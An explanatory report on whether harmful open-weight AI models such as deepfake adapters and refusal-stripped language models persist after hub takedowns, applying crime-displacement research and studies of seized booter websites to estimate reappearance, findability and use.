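# Do harmful open-weight AI models reappear after removal? Lessons from cybercrime takedowns

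## What is removed when a model is taken down

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its output. People share these models through hubs, which are websites that host model files. Hugging Face is the dominant hub and carries models of every kind, while Civitai specialises in image generation. Some uploaded models do harm or make harm easy. A deepfake model produces pictures, often sexual, of one real, identifiable person. An uncensored language model no longer refuses harmful requests. A hub's operators can delete such a model when they learn of it, but it may still circulate. Researchers have long studied the same problem with criminal websites, which often return after police seize them.

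In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the page was gone, but that the same account still offered another version of GLM-5.3, with its refusals removed, to anyone who accepted some conditions. The takedown closed one download link, but anyone who had already used it still has the complete model. That copy runs without a Hugging Face account or an internet connection, and Hugging Face cannot switch it off.

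The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, accepts in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that nobody can roll back an open-weight release, but adds that halting downloads can still slow its spread. How much the spread slows depends partly on what kind of file the hub has deleted and where else copies are stored.

### Full models, quantised copies and adapters

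The size of a model file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model in the October case, has 753 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026). At two bytes per weight, a common precision for published models, the file would be about 1.5 terabytes, more than many laptops can store.

A quantised copy stores the same weights less precisely, such as in four bits instead of sixteen. This cuts the file to about a quarter of its size and usually loses a little quality. Hobbyists make these copies, often in a file format called GGUF, so that models will run on ordinary computers. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) described a November 2026 scan of the whole hub that counted 226,310 GGUF repositories holding 2.56 petabytes. They average about 11 gigabytes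 each, so GLM-5.2 is much larger than average even after quantising.

An adapter is far smaller than the model it modifies. It changes what that model produces, for example so that it draws one particular person. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores a compact correction to them. Suppose one layer of the model is a table of weights W with d rows and k columns. Retraining the whole layer would produce d × k new numbers. LoRA trains two smaller tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the adapted layer is W + BA. The adapter stores only r × (d + k) numbers. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, it stores 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 128 times fewer. Adapters for image models commonly take up tens or hundreds of megabytes.

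The differences are easier to feel as waiting time. The last column assumes a steady connection of 100 megabits per second.

| File | Approximate size | Time to download |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter for an image model | 150 megabytes | 12 seconds |
| Average GGUF repository | 11 gigabytes | 15 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 at four bits per weight | 377 gigabytes | 8 hours |
| GLM-5.2 at sixteen bits per weight | 1.5 terabytes | 33 hours |

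One person with a one-terabyte disk could keep more than 6,000 adapters of that size and post them again in an afternoon or a weekend, depending on upload speed. Keeping a full copy of one of the largest language models takes dedicated storage, and running it takes hardware that few individuals own. Fewer people can therefore keep copies of the largest models, but a single holder with a fast connection could supply everyone else.

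Unlike a full model, an adapter does nothing without the base model it was made for. This rarely helps a moderator, because the base is typically a popular general-purpose image model with many lawful uses, and it stays online when the hub deletes the adapter.

### Where copies sit

A hub stores a model in a repository, which is a folder with its own web address, a description page and the model's files. Deleting the repository ends downloads from that address. If another user has published a copy or a quantised version, it is in a separate repository and stays up until the hub finds it too. Suspending the uploader's account takes down everything in that account but does not affect copies in other accounts.

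A hub cannot remove copies hosted on another hub. The November scan that Faisal described found five repositories whose files hid a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the victim's machine. Hugging Face disabled all five after 2,428 downloads, but one copy was still live on Ollama, a separate service that distributes models for use on home computers. Models banned elsewhere also turn up on Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced deepfake models there that users had saved from Civitai when it banned them in 2025.

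404 Media also found an index site, which lists models and links to copies stored elsewhere. Such a site may hold no weights itself. If its host shuts it down, the files it linked to stay online, but people who don't know their addresses lose an easy way to find them. If a hub deletes the files instead, the links stop working until someone replaces them.

Peer-to-peer networks have no central store of files. In BitTorrent, the best-known system, a file is stored in pieces on the computers of the people who share it, and a server called a tracker helps those computers find one another. The Korean PyTorch user group PyTorchKR (2026) examined a members-only tracker for open-weight models. At the end of November, the tracker's public catalogue listed 33 items totalling about 936 gigabytes, including 23 language models altered to stop refusing requests. To encourage preservation, the tracker gives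 members four times the normal credit for sharing a model of which only one copy exists. All 33 items matched the originals on Hugging Face by exact hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file it is computed from changes. All 30 source repositories were still online on 1 December, so members had made their copies before any takedown. Closing the tracker would stop it from connecting members but would not delete the files from their computers.

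Every other kind of copy begins with one on a private disk. A hub cannot delete that copy, and police can seize the computer that holds it only if they know whose computer it is.

### Demos and paid interfaces stop with their host

Much of what people use on a hub runs on the host's machines. Hugging Face's Spaces, for example, are demos that let people run a model from the browser with a click. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) counted 1.5 million Spaces and 2.9 million models in July 2026. A visitor to an image-editing Space uploads a photograph and gets an altered one back, but never receives the model's weights, so when Hugging Face shuts the Space down, everyone loses access to it at once.

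Paid interfaces work the same way. A company runs the model on its own servers and sells access, so it can filter requests, ban a customer or withdraw the service. The UK AI Security Institute contrasts open and closed models on this point. A developer that keeps its weights closed controls every point of access, while a company selling access to an open-weight model controls only its own service. If it withdraws that service, a competitor with the same weights can carry on selling access. Similarly, shutting a Space leaves the underlying model in place if that model has its own repository.

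For someone with no technical skill, the demo may matter more than the download. Margaret Wood Hassan, ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to Hugging Face in July after an audit found almost no safeguards in Spaces. She asked what review a Space goes through before it becomes public and how many Spaces the company has removed. She also cited the company's reported position that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform isn't technically possible. If so, the company has to rely mostly on removing Spaces after someone reports them.

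### What the hubs forbid, and who decides

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. It also bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker pointed out that the word "designed" leaves a wide gap, because removing a language model's refusals makes it more useful to attackers but doesn't show that anyone built it for attacks. The company did not answer when he asked why it had removed one model branded for cyberattacks and left others. But a clause in the policy lets the company moderate content outside the listed categories, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms.

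The version of the policy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, captured in August 2026, also requires uploaders to take steps, before posting a model, to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says it prompted that change by warning the company that Australians were using models downloaded from the hub to make abuse material, including depictions of real children. Hugging Face must now enforce the term when it learns of a breach, and the regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it fails to. eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) adds that platforms of this type may have to provide reporting tools and respond promptly to user reports.

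Anyone with a Hugging Face account can report a repository from a menu on its page, giving the reason as an ethical problem, a legal problem, a fault or something else. According to the company's *Moderation* guide, this opens a public discussion. The uploader and everyone else can read the complaint and reply, so a report may also alert people who want the model to download it while they can. Copyright holders can report separately by email. The company says it also searches for violations itself. A spokeswoman quoted in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* said its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines".

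Hugging Face's staff, sometimes very senior ones, decide whether to remove a model. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes how a co-founder removed a model that imitated the Chinese president's voice, while equivalent models of Joe Biden stayed up. *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, an older Hugging Face statement, lists steps milder than deletion for a model that users flag as high-risk: showing it less prominently, asking the owner to make it private, or gating it, so that visitors must request access or accept conditions. Uploaders can also tag a model as not suitable for every audience, which shows visitors a warning to click through before they reach the page.

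The old address of a deleted or private repository leads to an error page that gives no reason, so an outsider can't tell a takedown from a voluntary removal by the uploader. A disabled repository may keep its page, with a notice in place of the files. Some removals are reversed after the uploader challenges them, and a model restored this way is not a case of evasion. The uploader can contest a decision with the company and then, under EU law, before an outside dispute body. In copyright cases, the claimant has 14 US business days after a valid counter-notice to take legal action.

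Civitai's rule on real people is broader than Hugging Face's. Its *Policy Update* (2025) bans any model or image based on a real person, famous or not, even if the picture is innocent. The company attributed the change to demands from payment partners. Users can report models there too, and Civitai's moderators decide on the reports. When the rule took effect, uploaders kept access to their own files for a short period before removal, so the people best placed to post the files elsewhere had time to save them.

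In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced on 3 September that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and promised that the hub would stay open to models "from every model builder". The purchase is not complete, though some press reports describe it as done. In *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, Stan (2026) wrote on 28 October that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, and that Nvidia expected to close it in the first half of 2027.

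### Measuring a return

A takedown is the removal of a site, account or file by its host or the police, or at a rights holder's request. A mirror is a copy kept at another address. It can be older than the takedown, as the copies on the BitTorrent tracker were. A re-upload is a copy posted after the removal, on the same hub or another.

Removal delay is the time a harmful file stays up, and the figure means little unless its starting point is given. The first of the trojan-carrying models was uploaded on 22 November 2026, the researcher's public report followed on the 27th, and Faisal reported on the 28th that Hugging Face had disabled the model. The delay was up to six days from upload and about one day from the researcher's report.

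Return time is the time from a removal to the first working replacement or copy. It is zero for a model that already has a mirror online, but for a seized website it is zero only if the operators were already running a backup site. The reappearance rate is the share of removed models with at least one public copy still available after a stated time.

A takedown can leave most of the deleted models available elsewhere and still cut their downloads by 90%. Suppose a hub deletes 200 deepfake adapters, and 30 days later 120 of them have a public copy somewhere, a reappearance rate of 60%. Of those 120, 90 may have had mirrors before the takedown, so that only 30 are back because somebody responded to it. Searching for the victim's name might find only 40 of the 120, with the rest in repositories with meaningless titles. Together, the copies might get a tenth of the downloads that the originals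 did.

These invented figures measure three separate things: whether a copy exists, whether people can find it, and how much they use it. Existence is the easiest to establish because a single matching file proves it, although failing to find one proves little, since copies may be on private disks. Testing whether people can find a copy requires searching as an ordinary user would, without a list of addresses. Use is the hardest to measure because download counters miss copies that pass from person to person, and they count a file that someone never opened the same as one that someone runs every day.

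## What displacement theory predicts for a service and for a file

Criminologists call it displacement when an intervention shifts harmful activity instead of ending it. The usual objection to a local crackdown is that if police watch one corner, drug dealers will move to the next. Thomas Reppetto's 1976 article *Crime Prevention and the Displacement Phenomenon* listed five ways offenders might react: go elsewhere, wait, pick a different victim, change their method or take up another kind of crime. For years, few researchers checked whether offenders did any of these. *The crime displacement hypothesis*, an early test, reported that evaluators had neglected the question and that the few existing studies had many methodological problems.

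All five reactions have a counterpart on the hubs. If a hub deletes someone's deepfake adapter, that person can post it on another hub, wait until moderators lose interest, make an adapter of a different person, upload the same weights under a meaningless name, or sell finished pictures instead. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a British review of the research, adds a sixth type, in which new offenders take the place of the old ones. After the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking. This type may matter most for model files, because anyone who has downloaded a file can post it again, even if the original uploader has given up.

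Predictions about displacement depend on what drives offenders. If they are driven by a fixed disposition or social pressure, those blocked from one crime should turn to another. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, treated offending as a choice. In their account, an offender weighs effort, risk and reward, and each kind of crime offers its own mix of these, which they called its "choice-structuring properties". Someone who loses one opportunity will take up another only if it offers a similar mix and is worth the trouble. The prediction that crime will simply move assumes that offenders are mobile, flexible and rational, as Andresen (2010) notes in *Displacement*, but many are not very mobile.

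The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, in *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, names three factors that largely determine whether displacement occurs: how motivated offenders are, how well they know the alternatives, and whether suitable ones are close by. If a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant one. After police and street closures broke up a prostitution market in London, researchers found little evidence that the women had moved to other areas, and many had left the trade. Career criminals and people with an addiction to pay for are more likely to carry on. Those who do move tend to stay near the places they already know.

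The same reasoning allows for the opposite of displacement, called diffusion of benefits, in which harm also decreases in places the intervention did not target. Offenders may overestimate how far a crackdown reaches, or decide that the remaining opportunities aren't worth the effort. An uploader who sees one hub delete 200 adapters might not try a second hub, even if it would have accepted them.

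### How often crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that make a particular crime harder or riskier. Side effects could be checked in 102 of the evaluations, often in several ways, for a total of 574 checks. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The breakdown published by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds up to 572 checks, not 574.

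| What might shift | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Nearly half the checks concern place, and in those, diffusion was clearly more common than displacement. Displacement was more common for everything else, though there is much less evidence for this. Posting the same weights under a new name is a change of method, which only 49 checks cover.

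These percentages measure how often crime moved, not how much of it moved. Two reviewers marked each check according to whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises readers to treat the results as a general guide. Only 13 of the studies had enough data to compare amounts. In those, when crime moved nearby, the amount tended to be less than the measure had prevented. An older Dutch review, described in the Center's *Step 12*, reached a similar conclusion, finding no displacement in 22 of 55 studies and only partial displacement in the other 33. It is therefore not generally true that a crackdown just moves crime elsewhere.

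One exception resembles the problem with models. From 1970, Britain required steering locks on all new cars. New cars fell from 20.9% of cars stolen in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed about the same because thieves switched to older cars without locks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* calls this one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gains, at least in the short run. Older cars were common, and stealing one took no new skill. A copy of a deleted model on another hub is an equally close substitute if people know where to look.

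Later reviews mostly support the milder view. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviews 65 studies of policing concentrated on small, high-crime places. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of 78 tests, and the surrounding areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviews 43 studies of interventions in larger areas and finds no significant overall displacement or diffusion of benefits.

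CREST reports much higher shares, with 38 of 69 studies showing some displacement and 30 of 33 showing diffusion. The gap is partly because CREST counts studies, while Guerette and Bowers counted each check within a study. A study that looked for displacement in ten places and found it in one would count as one out of one in CREST's figure but one out of ten in theirs. CREST also warns that many of the studies had designs too weak to show that the intervention caused the change.

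Results vary a good deal between individual experiments. In the Brazilian city of Fortaleza, police set up 3,423 surprise roadblocks in 2012 and 2013, each lasting five or six hours. Carvalho and Guerra (2025), in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, estimated that a roadblock cut violent crime in its area by 35%. Crime rose by 6% just after the police left, but lasting deterrence over the next two or three days offset the rise, and no crime moved to blocks within 1.5 kilometres. They contrast this with a trial on 1,919 street segments in Bogotá, where extra patrols had almost no effect on the streets that received them and about 872 crimes moved to nearby streets.

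All of this evidence comes from streets, houses and shops, where moving takes time and carries risk. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) observes that cybercriminals can move their operations at practically no cost. It therefore can't be assumed that displacement is also partial online. If it is, something other than distance must be limiting it.

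### Measuring how much moved

*Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (Bowers and Johnson, 2003) proposed a measure called the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It uses three counts of activity, each taken before (0) and after (1) the intervention: A at the target, B in the place the activity may move to, and C in a control area that the intervention shouldn't affect.

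WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The second bracket measures whether the intervention worked in A, and the first measures what happened in neighboring B. Dividing by C removes any general rise or fall. *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing* (Cahill, 2011) explains how to read the result after a successful intervention. A positive value means that B improved along with A. A value between 0 and −1 means that some activity moved to B, but less than A lost. A value below −1 means that the intervention made matters worse overall.

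Suppose a hub deletes a group of deepfake models. Weekly downloads there fall from 10,000 to 1,000, while downloads of the same models elsewhere rise from 2,000 to 5,000. Downloads of unrelated models, used as the control, stay at 100,000. As a share of the control, downloads elsewhere change by 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 and downloads at the hub change by 0.01 − 0.10 = −0.09. Dividing the first change by the second gives a quotient of −0.33, which means the rise elsewhere offsets a third of the drop at the hub. Total downloads of the deleted models halve from 12,000 to 6,000.

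The quotient depends heavily on the control. If downloads of unrelated models had doubled to 200,000 over the same period, downloads on the other hubs would have been expected to rise from 2,000 to 4,000 without any takedown. The other hubs would then have only 1,000 more downloads than expected, the target hub would have 19,000 fewer, and the quotient would be −0.05. Bowers and Johnson list this dependence among the method's limits, along with the difficulty of showing that the intervention caused any change nearby. The quotient is also unreliable if the intervention failed. In Bogotá the patrolled streets barely changed, so the second bracket would be close to zero and the result could be almost any number.

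For models, B is the hardest part to choose. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises evaluators to include any place where they have a logical reason to expect movement, even if it is far from the target. Online, those places could include other hubs, index sites, chat groups and private trackers, most of which publish no download counts. If another 3,000 weekly downloads in the example had gone to a members-only tracker, the true quotient would be −0.67, but a researcher who watched only the public hubs would still calculate −0.33.

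### What has to survive a takedown

A service works only while everything it depends on keeps working. A booter, for example, is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. It needs someone to run it, working servers, a way to take payments and a way for customers to find it. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of police action against booters, describes subscriptions that start at a few dollars a month and let unskilled customers launch attacks. It argues that this businesslike setup also makes booters vulnerable to targeted interventions. When the site goes down, its customers are left with nothing they can use to launch attacks.

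Services come back if their operators are free to rebuild them. A loyal community may also follow its hosts. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that when internet companies cut off the harassment forum Kiwi Farms, activity shifted to the forum's own Telegram channels, which somebody still had to run, rather than to a rival forum.

A removed file can return if just one person with a copy reposts it. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded an adapter, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of reposting it within a month, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so the chance that a copy returns is about 99.3%. Now suppose a seized service can return only with its old operator, a new host and a way to take payments. If each is independently available with a probability of one half, the service has a one in eight chance of returning, and a thousand extra customers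 would not improve those odds much.

A takedown might still succeed if it deterred most potential uploaders or if few people had kept the file. If it deterred nine in ten of the people who would have posted the adapter, the chance of a return within the month would fall from 99.3% to 39%. If only 30 people had kept the file, as might happen with a language model larger than a terabyte, and each still had a 1 in 200 chance of posting it, the chance of a return would be 14%. These figures assume that holders act independently, but a call to save a banned model could prompt many of them to post it at once, and one person's re-upload could persuade the rest not to bother.

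Reposting a file is the kind of alternative that Cornish and Clarke's theory predicts people will choose. It requires little effort, the uploader has done it before, and the second hub works much like the first. A hub also normally lets anyone open an account, whereas street dealers may keep newcomers out of their territory.

The people who use the model face a different choice. They have to learn that a copy exists, find it and perhaps install new software. Someone who made pictures through a browser demo may not regard a download as a substitute, just as the shoplifter doesn't regard the distant supermarket as one. So the theory predicts that a copy of a popular model will return quickly but that its use will recover only in part, with the most determined users coming back first.

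Neither prediction covers the people who already have the file, since the takedown doesn't interrupt them. A fall in visits to a booter means fewer people are ordering attacks, but a fall in a model's downloads means only that fewer new people are getting it. A quotient based on downloads also leaves out the people who already have the model.

### How fast removal has to be

Most hubs will face more than one re-upload of a popular model, so they need to know how quickly to delete each copy to keep the model hard to find. We can estimate this roughly by assuming that new copies appear at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) per week, and that each stays online for an average of D weeks after upload.

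In a year, 52λ copies appear and spend a total of 52λD weeks online. Dividing that total by 52 weeks gives an average of λD copies online at any one time.

The chance that at least one copy is online is 1 − e^(−λD), where e is about 2.718. To derive this, we divide the past into very short slices of time. The probability that a copy appeared in a slice s weeks ago and is still online is λ, times the length of the slice, times the chance that a copy lasts longer than s weeks. The chance that no slice has left a copy online is the product of the chances that each one hasn't. As the slices get shorter, this product approaches e raised to minus the sum of the probabilities for all the slices. That sum is λD, because the chances of lasting longer than s, added up over every s, come to the average lifetime D. The chance that no copy is online is therefore e^(−λD). The result holds even if lifetimes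 vary widely, as long as their average is D.

With five re-uploads a week, the model gives these values:

| Average time online | Average number of copies online | Chance that at least one is online |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 2 days | 1.4 | 76% |
| 1 day | 0.7 | 51% |
| 3.5 hours | 0.1 | 10% |

At five re-uploads a week, cutting the average time to delete a copy from two weeks to two days reduces the average number of copies online by 86%, but someone who looks at a random moment will still find one three times out of four. To push that chance below 10%, λD (the re-upload rate times the average time a copy stays online) has to be under about 0.105, which means deleting each copy within about 3.5 hours on average. Halving the re-upload rate helps as much as halving the deletion time. With only one re-upload a week, the hub would have nearly 18 hours on average to delete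 each copy.

D is counted from upload, so a hub that acts within an hour of every complaint still has a D of about two days if complaints usually take two days to arrive. Measured delays for other kinds of harmful material range from hours to months.

Displacement complicates the calculation because λD, the average number of copies online, must be added up across hosts. Suppose four of the five weekly copies go to a hub that deletes them after a day, and the fifth goes to a site that takes eight weeks. On average, the hub has 0.6 copies online and the slow site has eight. If the hub cut its delay to an hour, the total would fall only from 8.6 to about 8. One slow host can therefore account for nearly all the copies online, although people may not find it.

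This model keeps λ the same whatever the hub does. Some uploaders will give up after a deletion or a ban, which lowers λ and means the table overstates availability. Publicity about a takedown could raise λ for a while. The results also differ if a single uploader checks the page and posts again only when the last copy has gone. If that uploader waits 1/λ on average before posting, which here is 1.4 days, the AI model is available for a share D ÷ (D + 1/λ) of the time. With a two-day removal delay, that share is 59%, compared with 76% in the table. With a 3.5-hour delay, it is 9%, compared with 10%.

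It also treats every online copy as findable. If only one re-upload in five has a name that a searcher would think of, only one findable copy appears each week, and a two-day delay gives the searcher a 25% chance of finding one. Copies with recognisable names probably also attract complaints sooner, so the real chance may be lower. Casual users are less likely to find the other four copies, but anyone who gets the address from an index site or a friend can still reach them.

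Copies that nobody reports distort the calculation most. Suppose a model is re-uploaded five times a week, and the hub deletes 19 of every 20 copies within an hour but never detects the other one. The hub would gain an undetected copy every four weeks on average and have about 13 after a year. The average lifetime and the number of copies online would both keep growing without limit. A researcher who averaged only the copies that the hub had removed would still report a delay of an hour or less.

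## Seized criminal websites: how many returned and how much use they regained

When police seize a website, researchers can measure how quickly it returns, estimate how many visitors follow it and, for some crimes, compare the number of offences before and after the seizure. Booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, are the best-measured cases because every attack crosses networks that other people monitor. Many seized booters return within days, but with far fewer visitors. The total number of attacks still recovers soon because other booters take over.

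### Booters seized in 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. Police arrested six people in the US and one in Britain. A second wave on 5 May 2023 took 13 addresses from 11 booters, nine of which had lost an address in December. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, researchers working with the police compared visits, attacks and conversations before and after each wave. They had been checking booters every Monday, covering 207 booters over two years. They also hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, so their logs recorded everyone who tried to visit one.

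Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 (52%) came back, with a median return time of 19 hours. A few took much longer, which raised the average to 66 hours. Most of the new addresses kept the old name and changed only the ending, such as .com to .net. The other 23 never reappeared. Two of their operators publicly gave up and advertised their source code or looked for freelance work, and the rest went quiet.

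All 11 booters in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Nine of the 11 operators had already come back once, so the second wave mostly hit people who had proved persistent, and the rise in the return rate from 52% to 100% doesn't show that seizures had stopped working. The operators seem to have waited longer before buying a new address, but the typical site was then running within two hours, compared with eight in December. The timing analysis covers only newly registered addresses, not the eight older ones that operators put back into use. Someone with a spare address could presumably return faster.

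Customers returned more slowly than the sites did. The seized addresses had drawn 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and two weeks after the first wave their replacements drew about 5,000. The researchers put the loss at 80–90%, although these rounded figures imply 75–80%. Both estimates compare the 25 booters that returned with all 48 that police seized, so they include customers of booters that no longer existed. If all 48 had been equally popular, the 25 would have had 10,000 to 13,000 visits a day in total before the seizure and would have lost 52–62% of them. But five addresses received 41% of the visits to seized sites, so the typical returning booter may have lost more or less than that.

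The replacements that followed the second wave drew almost no visitors. By the end of September 2023, all the old and new addresses together drew about 4,000 visits a day.

The researchers' logs begin only when police redirected each address. For earlier visits, and for visits to the new sites, they relied on Similarweb, which estimates web traffic from samples. Its estimates were lower than the logged counts but closely correlated with them (0.81). Some customers never open the website, because smaller booters resell the capacity of larger ones and send their orders automatically. In the logs, these automatic orders fell from about 1,400 sessions a day to under 300 within a week. Months later, one customer was still requesting three-hour attacks from a seized site, apparently unaware that it no longer worked.

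### Whether there were fewer attacks

Visits to these sites could fall while customers ordered attacks elsewhere, so the researchers also examined four sets of attack records. Many booters use reflection. The attacker sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Reflection relies on UDP, an internet protocol that doesn't check who sent a message.

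Two of the record sets, Hopscotch and AmpPot, come from decoy servers that appear exploitable and log the requests they receive. The third comes from Netscout, a security company whose customers share alerts about attacks on their networks, including attacks over TCP, a protocol that requires a two-way exchange before data can flow. The fourth comes from the running totals of attacks that about three-quarters of booters display on their own websites.

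| Records | Weekly attacks before the first wave | Weekly attacks after | Simple fall | Fall in the statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Netscout, TCP attacks | 300,000 | 240,000 | 20% | 1% (not significant) |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

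The last column converts the study's regression coefficients into percentages. The study used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. The model predicts each week's attacks from the long-term trend, the time of year and whether the week falls in the period after a seizure. A coefficient of b for that period multiplies the expected count by e^b. For Hopscotch, b is −0.499 and e^−0.499 is about 0.61, so attacks ran 39% below the expected level. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction is wide, from 3% to 62%.

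According to the researchers, the first wave of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%. The drop lasted about six weeks at most, after which Hopscotch recorded more attacks than before it. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the records.

Even the first drop is hard to interpret because it coincided with Christmas. The model has a separate term for Christmas 2021, when there was no such operation. Hopscotch attacks fell by 37% then, almost as much as after the seizures, and Netscout's UDP attacks fell by 18%, slightly more than after the seizures. The other two datasets showed no significant fall that Christmas, but all four did in 2022, when Netscout's UDP attacks also reached their lowest level. The researchers conclude that the seizures probably contributed, but they treat their estimate of the effect as an upper bound.

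Each set of records also has a weakness. The decoys don't record attacks sent directly to the victim, and attackers may avoid the decoys. Netscout's customers share only alerts of medium severity or higher, which a typical five- or ten-minute booter attack may not trigger. Booter operators have a reason to inflate their own totals. All four sets of records dipped together, which is more convincing than a dip in any one of them.

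To learn how people reacted, the researchers followed 52 Telegram channels run by booters and read 1,704 posts on Hack Forums, a large hacking forum. Over two months, messages in the seized booters' channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300. Forum members described booters as legal less often than they had five years earlier, and mentioned the risk of arrest more often. Neither source gives a fair sample of customers, because most people posting in the channels were the owners and Hack Forums had banned booter adverts in 2016.

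Visits to the returning booters stayed low, but attacks recovered. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the self-reported attacks, survived both waves and stayed about the same size. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the same researchers, attributes the recovery to various smaller services. Similarly, an uploader whose deepfake models are deleted from a model hub might lose most of their following while other people's models meet the same demand, and a study that tracked only the deleted models would miss this.

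### Two views of the 2018 seizures

The FBI had tried the same approach four years earlier. On 19 December 2018, it seized 15 booter addresses and announced three arrests. Two teams studied the operation separately and disagreed about whether it had helped victims.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues used decoy-server records and the same kind of regression, fitted to data from June 2016 to April 2019. Attacks were 32% below the expected level for ten weeks. Attacks on US targets were down 49%, while those on French targets barely changed, perhaps because French speakers had their own booters. The team regard such differences between countries as evidence that police action caused the drops.

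Some of the links they found between events and drops in attacks could be coincidence, however. They first looked for periods when attacks dropped well below the trend and then matched these to events in the news, with many arrests, trials and seizures to choose from. The largest drop, 40% for eight weeks, followed the sentencing of the creators of the Mirai botnet, yet they conclude that court cases have no consistent effect.

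*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) compared traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers over the 30 and 40 days before and after the seizures. The team bought attacks on its own equipment to learn what booter traffic looks like. After the seizures, requests to servers that attackers use for reflection fell sharply. At the exchange, requests to memcached servers, a commonly abused type, fell to about a quarter of their earlier level. But the team found no significant fall in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of systems under attack. It argues that seizing a booter's website leaves the vulnerable servers online for others to exploit.

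The teams disagree partly because they counted different things. The decoys log both small and large attacks, whereas Kopp and colleagues' count of victims included only attacks that used one protocol, peaked above one gigabit per second and came from more than ten servers. Collier and colleagues add that a comparison of a few months can't account for seasonal changes. It isn't clear whether attacks rise or fall over the holidays. Police time these operations for Christmas because they expect a rise, but in 2021 attacks fell in two of the four sets of records.

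The 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Customers who moved to smaller booters often stayed only briefly, because they overloaded the sites, which then stopped working properly. New users can't overload a downloaded model in this way.

### Seizures since 2024

Police have continued to seize booters, at a faster pace. In December 2024 they seized 27 and arrested three operators. *Operation PowerOFF* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in April 2026 police took down 53 addresses, arrested four suspects and gained access to databases holding more than three million user accounts. Police are now warning the users they identified. Visitors to the seized sites see a banner saying that police have been seizing booters' databases for years (US Department of Justice, 2026).

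These numbers measure the size of the operations, not their effect. The attack records in *Assessing the Aftermath* end in June 2023, so they can't show whether this run of seizures achieved more than the earlier waves.

The Justice Department seized the booter NightmareStresser in September 2026, nearly four years after seizing another address connected to it (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). According to court documents, customers had used NightmareStresser for hundreds of attacks since 2022. Security experts put its user base at more than 550,000.

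### Drug markets and botnets

Dark-web drug markets host many independent dealers, who can sell on another market when police close one. Operation Onymous, an international raid on such markets in November 2014, reduced the number of active dealers for about two months, according to research by Décary-Hétu that Collier and colleagues summarise. Drug purchases fell by less, and the raid had no lasting effect on the trade.

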